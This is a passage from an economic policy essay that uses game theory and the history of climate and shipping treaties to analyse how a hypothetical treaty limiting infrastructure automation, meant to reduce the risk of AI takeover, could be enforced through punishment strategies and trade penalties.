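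This works only if next year's payoff is worth at least 78% of this year's, compared with 35% under the grim strategy. It also assumes that the others notice cheating within a year. After five years of undetected cheating, the cheat has gained 8. Each year of punishment lowers its payoff by only 2.04, so the four would have to stay automated for four years to cancel that gain, even if nobody discounted the future.

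Asheim and Holtsmark, in *Pareto-efficient climate agreements*, extend the result to countries that can choose any level of emissions. They find that a fully efficient agreement can always be renegotiation-proof if countries are patient enough, so countries don't have to choose between a strict treaty with few members and a weak one with many.

Most of the losses fall on states that did nothing wrong. While four states automate, the other five keep their posts and get 0.96 each instead of 3. Including the year of the violation, each of these five bystanders loses 2.56, while the cheat and the punishers lose 0.44 each.

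The bystanders would therefore like to stop the punishment. Froyn and Hovi's plan passes Farrell and Maskin's test because the test requires every state to agree before they can renegotiate, and the four punishers would refuse. But forgiving would lose the punishers only 0.07 each. The five bystanders could compensate them by paying about 0.05 each, and save 2.04. Barrett had already considered punishment by a subset of states in an appendix. He rejected it because he required that no state other than the cheat want to forgive, and he found that allowing payments between these states did not help. His stricter test seems more realistic when governments can bargain freely.

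The treaty would also have to specify which four states punish. Fujita and Takashima describe a plan by Asheim and colleagues in which countries form two regional agreements and only the cheating state's own region responds. In the ten-state example, two treaties with five members each would cover every state. If one state cheated, the other four in its region would automate for a year and get 3.07 each, the same as before. This gives each state a clear duty, but most of the loss falls on the other region.

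Another way to get every state to join is to ask less of each. Fujita and Takashima also explain Barrett's "consensus treaty", in which all countries make smaller cuts in pollution. Applied to the ten states, the formula allows a treaty in which each keeps up to 37% of its posts, if cost and risk both rise in proportion to the share automated. After a violation, the cheat would fill all its posts for a year and the other nine would cut theirs to 24%. None of the nine would lose by this. But all ten states together would gain only 11.1 a year, less than the 15 gained when five states keep every post.

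Heitzig and colleagues, whose work Fujita and Takashima also review, suggest shifting obligations towards past offenders while keeping the total constant. Under an automation treaty, this would punish offenders without requiring anyone to add to the danger. But if the treaty already reserved every useful post for humans, an offender would have no more posts to reserve.

### When the harm cannot be undone

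All these punishments rest on the assumption that the added danger disappears when people return to their posts. Suppose instead that a state that automates for even one year permanently leaves behind a tenth of the full risk, perhaps because AI systems have learned to run its grid and have hidden copies of what they learned. Four punishers would then each gain 0.07 in the year of punishment but lose 1.6 in every later year, so they would refuse to punish.

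Permanent risk would also make a brief violation less attractive. A state that automates for one year gains 2 but loses 0.4 every year from then on, so it ends up worse off if δ is above 0.8. A state that means to stay automated is harder to deter, because it gains 2 every year and is still 1.6 better off each year after losing the 0.4.

If instead the risk could fall again but the four punishers could not rehire their crews, only six states would have human posts after the cheat had made amends. Since a treaty in this example holds five at most, one of the six would do better by leaving, and the punishment meant to preserve a treaty of ten states would have reduced it to five.

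Fujita and Takashima report a more hopeful result for greenhouse gases that build up and slowly decay. Kratzsch and colleagues found that punishment by only some of the countries could still support broad or even full participation, and that agreement was easier for long-lasting gases than for short-lived ones. But a takeover could stop governments from cooperating later, whereas a few extra years of emissions by a few countries would not, so it would be reckless to punish a state by raising the chance of a takeover.

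### When one defection is enough

Under the weakest-link rule, the threat to automate is much more credible. Once one state has automated and refuses to stop, the others want to automate anyway, so none has to be persuaded to punish it.

The first state to automate would also hurt itself, even if no one found out. Slow detection therefore doesn't make cheating profitable, although it leaves the other nine exposed to a danger they don't know about. If the cheating state realised its mistake and brought its workers back, the others could safely forgive it, because they wouldn't need to punish it to deter others from automating.

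None of this deters a sceptical state like the earlier one with H = 0.4. Such a state prefers universal automation to the treaty, so threatening it with universal automation is not a punishment.

### A test with students

In *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, Helland and Hovi (2004) tested Barrett's repeated game on 40 students in Oslo. The students played in groups of five or ten. In each round, each student received some money and could either keep it or give all of it to the group. Each contribution paid every member 3 units. After each round there was a 90% chance of another, so nobody knew when the game would end. One session lasted 48 rounds.

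Barrett's theory makes two odd predictions here. More people should contribute when contributing costs more, because those who stop contributing to punish others then lose less by doing so. With costs of 6, 12 and 21 units, three, five and seven people should contribute. These numbers should also not depend on the size of the group.

| Group size | Cost of contributing | Predicted share | Observed share | Observed after an explanation |
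|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 60% | 43% | 54% |
| 5 | 12 | 100% | 17% | 16% |
| 10 | 6 | 30% | 50% | 52% |
| 10 | 12 | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 21 | 70% | 23% | 24% |

Higher costs reduced contributions in every comparison. Larger groups also had more contributors, particularly when the cost was 12. For the last column, Helland and Hovi explained the predicted strategy to the students and told them who was supposed to contribute, so they didn't have to work out whose turn it was. The results still didn't match the predictions.

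The test has two weaknesses. The students could not talk to each other, which is a serious limitation for a theory about renegotiation, although theorists disagree about whether talking should matter. Helland and Hovi had also told them that the experiment was about climate cooperation. Students who later said they had cared about the climate contributed much more, even though their choices could not affect it, so they may not have been motivated by the experiment's payoffs.

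Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on the prediction of five members, or on the claim that more states join when restraint is expensive. Under an automation treaty, states will probably keep more posts if keeping them is cheap. The results are also somewhat encouraging, because contributions did not decline over time the way they usually do in games with a known last round. Helland and Hovi also describe an earlier two-player experiment by Roth and Murnighan that fits the calculations about patience, because people cooperated less when the game was less likely to continue.

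### Countries that left climate treaties

A penalty for breaking a treaty has little force if a state can leave first, as Barrett's argument about participation implies. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, gave notice in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and left a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty for missing its target. Fujita and Takashima give the United States as an example of a country that deviated from the protocol, though it signed the treaty but never ratified it.

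The United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That same month, the Trump administration announced that the United States would also leave the UN's 1992 climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was negotiated. No remaining member appears to have raised its own emissions to punish a country for leaving.

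Barrett points out that if a threat is credible, nobody defects and nobody has to carry it out, so a lack of punishment does not by itself refute the theory. But these countries did leave, which means any threats they faced were too weak or too hard to believe. Barrett notes that Kyoto had no mechanism for deterring free-riders, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with countries outside it.

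The American exits also show a limit of models that treat a state as one player with fixed preferences. Each exit followed the election of a president who rejected a predecessor's policy, and the return followed another election. The country could rejoin the Paris Agreement within weeks because that took little more than a signature. If a government had automated the power grid and dismissed the crews, its successor could sign just as quickly but might need years to train new crews before it could comply.

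## Trade restrictions and shared technical standards

If members punish a state by automating their own infrastructure, they add to the danger that the treaty is meant to reduce. They could instead restrict trade with it through tariffs, export bans or rules about which ships may enter their ports. Large enough penalties would turn the prisoners' dilemma into an assurance game.

### When joining starts to pay

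In the ten-state example, staying out of the treaty is worth 1.6 more than joining, however many others have joined. Suppose each member now imposes a trade penalty that costs every outsider 0.4 and costs the member nothing. If k other states are members, joining pays when

0.4 × k > 1.6

or in other words when there are more than four of them.

If the treaty has only four members, a member that leaves loses 1.2 in penalties from the other three but gains 1.6, so it leaves. The next member has even more reason to leave, and the treaty collapses. But if there are five members, an outsider loses 2 in penalties and does better by joining. Each new member raises the penalty for staying out, until all ten states have joined. Each state then gets 3 more than if everyone automated, while a state that left would get only 1 more.

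In theory, the five states that would form a treaty even without penalties could bring in the other five by adding one.

A penalty also works on a state that doesn't believe in the danger. The sceptical state with H = 0.4 gains 1.96 by staying out, so it too would join once there were five other members. This is a big advantage over threats to automate, which don't worry a sceptic at all. But the sceptic would be acting against its own judgement, and Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, not against countries with no interest in what a treaty protects. The other nine states could instead pay the sceptic about 0.07 each to make up the 0.6 it expects to lose under the treaty.

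The penalty has to grow with the gain from automating. If better machines raised g from 1 to 3, staying out would be worth 3.6. Penalties of 0.4 from all nine other states would only just cancel that, so no state would gain by joining.

### What a penalty costs the members

A tariff raises prices for the members' own consumers, and an export ban reduces their companies' sales. Members may accept these losses if the penalty works, because each of them gains 0.51 when one more state keeps its posts. If the outsider holds out, they bear the losses and gain nothing. When five members face five outsiders, each member is only 0.44 better off than if everyone automated, so a loss of more than 0.09 per outsider would leave it worse off than with no treaty.

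Threats are easier to believe if the members would benefit from carrying them out. An outsider that automates takes 0.11 of business from each other state. A member could impose a tariff just high enough to win its own share back, and would gain from doing so if the tariff cost its consumers less than 0.11. But the outsider would lose only 1 in total from nine such tariffs, which leaves it 0.6 better off outside the treaty. To remove that remaining gain, the members would have to accept losses themselves.

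### If outsiders hit back

So far the outsiders have put up with the penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that they would retaliate, because a country refrains from imposing tariffs on others only if they refrain too. A state that joins then escapes the members' penalties but faces penalties from the remaining outsiders. In their model, joining pays when the number of other members is more than

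(N − 1)/2 + (gain from staying out)/(2 × penalty)

For the ten states, this gives 4.5 + 1.6/0.8 = 6.5, so a state joins only once at least seven others have. The five states that would form a treaty anyway are no longer enough to get the others to join.

| Loss each penalty causes | Other members needed, no retaliation | Other members needed, equal retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Joining never pays | Joining never pays |
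| 0.2 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 6 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 6 |

With retaliation, a state gains by joining only if more than half of the other states are members, however severe the penalty. Staying out is therefore the safer choice for a state that knows nothing about the others' plans. If each of the other nine is as likely to join as not, the state expects the same trade losses either way, so it stays out and keeps the 1.6. Without retaliation, it would expect to lose 1.8 in penalties by staying out, so it would join.

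Barrett and Dannenberg tested the version with retaliation on groups of five students at two German universities. Each group could keep trade separate from contributions to a shared good, or link the two so that contributors and non-contributors imposed tariffs on each other. The instructions didn't mention trade. Under one rule, a single vote was enough to link them for the whole group. Under the other, linking required enough votes to make contributing the better choice for the other players, and those who voted for it had to contribute.

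When the gains from trade were small, all 20 groups under the single-vote rule tried linking, but fewer than half got their members to contribute. Most groups that failed never recovered. Under the other rule, only 40% of the groups linked at the first opportunity, but three quarters did eventually, and in the last phase every member of those groups contributed. With larger gains from trade, 15 of the 19 groups that tried linking under the single-vote rule succeeded. An automation treaty with trade penalties should therefore take effect only when enough states have ratified it to make joining attractive to the others. If a few governments imposed the tariffs on their own, they might start a trade war without securing a treaty.

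### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty with trade penalties. It bans its members from trading CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, with countries outside the treaty. If only some countries had stopped making CFCs, factories could have moved to the others and sold their products back, a problem economists call leakage. The ban closed members' markets to such factories and cut outsiders off from members' supplies.

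Leakage, the movement of production abroad, usually makes it harder for a few countries to protect the environment alone. Barrett points out that it also made the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions believable, since members would have restricted trade to prevent leakage. The protocol took effect only after a minimum number of countries had joined, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite research by Ulrich Wagner showing that early members caused others to follow. By the late 1990s the OECD counted 163 ratifications. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Barrett reports that this worked. The protocol also included a threat to ban products made with CFCs, but the parties never needed to carry it out.

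It is hard to say how much credit the trade ban deserves. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other things that made the problem easier. People understood the risk of skin cancer, scientists agreed about the cause, and industry had reasonable substitutes for CFCs. The benefits outweighed the costs for most countries, and rich countries paid poor ones to comply. Hardly any of this is true of automation so far.

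Other treaties restrict trade with non-members too. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) discusses the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste, and explains that such rules are meant to encourage countries to join and to stop non-members from benefiting without contributing. According to TESS, a forum on trade and the environment, negotiators of a plastics treaty have considered similar rules. In all of these treaties, the restricted goods are closely connected to the harm the treaty addresses. That would be true of a ban on selling robots that could fill human posts, but not of a tariff on furniture from a country that had automated its infrastructure.

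### Tankers and the ports that admit them

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, changed shipowners' incentives through a technical standard. Oil tankers used to carry seawater as ballast in their empty cargo tanks and pump the oily water into the sea, which was very hard to detect. MARPOL required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can check for in port.

A tanker without segregated ballast tanks can still earn its owner money if one port in ten turns it away, but it is almost worthless if nine do. Each port that required the tanks therefore gave shipowners more reason to adopt the standard. Barrett and Dannenberg credit MARPOL's success to this effect and to coastal states' incentive to keep dirty tankers out. Parties apply the same rules to ships from countries outside the treaty, so an owner can't escape them by registering a ship in another country.

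The coastal states gave up little by enforcing the standard, because they were protecting their own beaches. But a port that turned away ships from an automated harbour would lose those ships' business and get only a small share of the reduction in takeover risk.

### Climate clubs and Europe's border charge

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade to make countries cut greenhouse gases. Members of a club would agree on a price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, the only stable coalitions without penalties are ones that cut emissions very little, while small trade penalties can produce a large stable coalition. Peterson's *Climate Club*, a proposal based on this work, summarises the result as high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a ton with a tariff of 4%. Going further would require cheaper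 technology.

As in the ten-state example, a more demanding treaty in Nordhaus's model needs a heavier penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg note that all, some or none of the countries join his club, depending on the carbon price and the tariff. They also object that the countries all agree beforehand not to retaliate, which is hard to believe, and that a computer algorithm picks the equilibrium, so the results don't show whether real governments would find it difficult to reach. Bourany (2024) builds on Nordhaus's model but chooses the members, the carbon price and the tariff together. The same choice would arise with an automation treaty, since a shorter list of human posts would need a smaller tariff.

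Ordinary trade can't replace trade penalties. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (Eichner and Pethig, 2013) adds a world fuel market to a standard model in which the coalition moves first. Stable coalitions can then be significantly larger, but total emissions are only slightly lower than with no treaty. An automation treaty might likewise attract many signatories but reduce automation only slightly.

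The European Union's carbon border charge is milder than Nordhaus's tariff. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other products. Importers pay roughly what European producers pay for their emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. In 1999 Barrett thought such charges impractical because he considered it virtually impossible to work out the emissions from producing every traded good. The EU has partly avoided this problem by covering only a few basic materials.

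India and China have criticised the charge, and Russia complained about it to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2025. Turkey responded as the EU would hope, passing a climate law that provides for its own carbon market so that its exporters can pay at home. But the charge mainly removes the advantage of producing in a country with weaker rules, much like a tariff that recovers 0.11 of lost business in the example. An outsider would still keep whatever it gained at home.

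### Where an automation treaty would have leverage

Treaty members could not put tariffs on another country's tap water or most of its electricity, so they would have to put them on other goods. With a flat tariff like Nordhaus's, they would not have to calculate how much automated electricity went into each product. Members would gain nothing directly from the tariff because there is no lost business to win back. But the penalties could be small. With r = 0, staying out is worth only 0.6, so nine members would each need to impose a loss of just over 0.07.

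Countries that share a power grid could act more directly by requiring people in each other's control rooms as a condition of the connection. Since blackouts can spread across borders, a government might want this to protect itself.

Ports offer more leverage because a ship has to unload somewhere. Treaty members could charge higher fees to ships that had loaded at an automated port, or refuse to admit them. But a container looks the same whether a person or a machine loaded it, and its owner could move it to another ship on the way, so inspectors would have to rely on shipping records.

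Export bans on equipment seem more promising. If members refused to sell outsiders the robots and software that can fill human posts, outsiders would find it harder to automate. A ban would therefore reduce the danger from automation as well as the gain from staying out of the treaty. It would work best if outsiders couldn't buy the same machines elsewhere or make their own. China builds most of the world's large port cranes, so a ban without China would have little effect on ports. Manufacturers in member countries would also lose customers and would surely complain.

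A technical standard would spread like MARPOL's only if sharing it brought some benefit. It is hard to see what that benefit would be for most human posts. A power station with a human crew is no more useful to its owner when a power station on another continent has one too. Ships may be an exception. If many ports required every ship to have a crew able to steer it by hand, a ship built without a bridge would have few places to go. Each port would also have its own reason for the rule, because it would want someone on board in an emergency.

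However, automated systems could have their own standard. Suppose a state gains 0.4 for each other state that uses the same standard. If only the human-run standard brings this benefit, a state is better off joining once more than four others have. If automated ports gain the same benefit from sharing a standard, the threshold rises from four to 6.5, as it does with retaliation. An industry that has already connected its automated ports would be hard to bring back to the human-run standard.

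Automation could also make the penalties more expensive for members to impose. An outsider that automates its factories and ports may become the cheapest supplier of many goods, so each tariff would make the members' consumers pay more. If a member loses 0.2 for each penalty of 0.4 it imposes, and outsiders don't retaliate, a state benefits from joining only if there are at least six other members, instead of five. Members would also give up more as the outsiders' machines improved. Leakage, however, would increase support for the tariffs, because companies losing business to automated competitors would lobby for them.

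### How the United States opposed a shipping rule

Large countries outside a treaty can retaliate before its penalties take effect. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft of its Net-Zero Framework, which would have set a fuel standard for ships and charged them for emissions above a limit.

The United States withdrew from the April talks and warned other governments that it might take "reciprocal measures". Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) reports that Washington escalated its threats just before the final decision in October, listing possible measures against countries that supported the framework, including sanctions, port fees and restrictions on visas and port access.

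Governments then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some of the 57 had supported the framework in April. If five of the 57 had voted against adjourning, the meeting would have continued.

The dispute continued after the delay. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* describes a draft State Department cable, written before the April 2026 talks, that sought to end consideration of the framework. After those talks, department spokesperson Pigott said in *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (2026) that American diplomats had forced the IMO to negotiate on alternatives without a carbon tax. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reports that the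 framework remained largely intact after another round in September.

In December 2026, however, the IMO again did not vote. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most parties still supported the framework, including the EU, China and Brazil. Delegates instead approved the outline of a weaker text, which might let companies invest in their own green projects, and even profit from them, instead of paying into a common fund. New rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Tuvalu's transport minister said his country might go to the International Court of Justice (ABC News, *Countries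 again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026).

American threats were probably not the only cause. Saudi Arabia, which proposed the adjournment, and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose a carbon price. Dominguez also mentioned changes of government and unexpected conflicts. Still, MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) attributes the original delay to American pressure, and without that pressure it is hard to explain why supporters changed sides within six months.

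In the ten-state example, a large outsider could break up a treaty in a similar way. Suppose the other nine states are members. A member that left would gain 1.6 but lose 3.2 in penalties from the remaining eight, so the large state would have to threaten it with a loss of more than 1.6 to make it leave. After three members have left, a threatened loss of just over 0.4 is enough to make the next one leave. The large state could therefore start with the member that depends on it most, and each departure would make the next easier to force.

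A treaty among willing states would be less vulnerable than the framework in one respect, because it wouldn't need its opponents' votes. But those states would still have to sell their goods to the United States.

### Would members carry out the penalties?

A trade penalty is in some ways more credible than a threat to automate. A government can impose a tariff within weeks and remove it just as fast, without dismissing any crane drivers or adding to the risk of takeover. Dockworkers and companies that compete with automated producers would support the tariff. The Russian case suggests that hinting at a penalty can be enough when the members' market is important to the offender.

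The record on climate change is much less encouraging. In 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, urged countries to sign no more trade agreements with powers that don't respect the Paris Agreement. Negotiators had considered options for trade measures in an early draft of that agreement, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that no climate agreement up to 2019 was linked to trade. If governments have been unwilling to restrict trade over a danger that most of them accept, they will probably be less willing to do so over AI takeover, which some of them consider a hoax.

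Treaty members could instead reward each other for joining by lowering the tariffs between them. This would cause less conflict, but Barrett and Dannenberg point out that tariffs were already low when they wrote, so countries would gain much less from lower tariffs than they would lose from higher ones.

Trade law would be a further obstacle. WTO rules generally require a member to treat similar goods from all other members alike. Barrett thought it fairly obvious that the Montreal Protocol's sanctions broke this principle, although nobody had complained by 1999. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the WTO's position on climate penalties as ambiguous, but past rulings suggest that it would be more likely to accept measures agreed by many countries than measures imposed by one country alone. The rules make exceptions, such as for measures necessary to protect human life. A government that relied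 on this exception would have to convince a panel that a tariff on unrelated goods, such as furniture, was necessary to protect people from AI.

Port rules might be easier to defend. O'Leary explains in *Freedom to Regulate the High Seas* that a state may set conditions for entering its ports as long as it acts in good faith, doesn't discriminate and doesn't abuse its rights. A requirement that every ship carry a crew, whatever its flag, would fit those limits better than a surcharge on ships from particular countries.

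The size of the members probably matters more than the law. A group of small states could hardly pressure the United States or China into keeping people in those jobs. But if the two powers had already agreed to limit their own automation, they could penalize countries that stayed out. In the earlier example, where each power accounts for 30% of the takeover risk and each of eight small states for 5%, a small state gains 1.8 by staying out. If each power imposed a loss of a little more than 0.9 on every outsider, all eight would do better to join. The small states could not retaliate effectively, though they might fairly object to having their infrastructure policy set by the two countries that created most of the danger.
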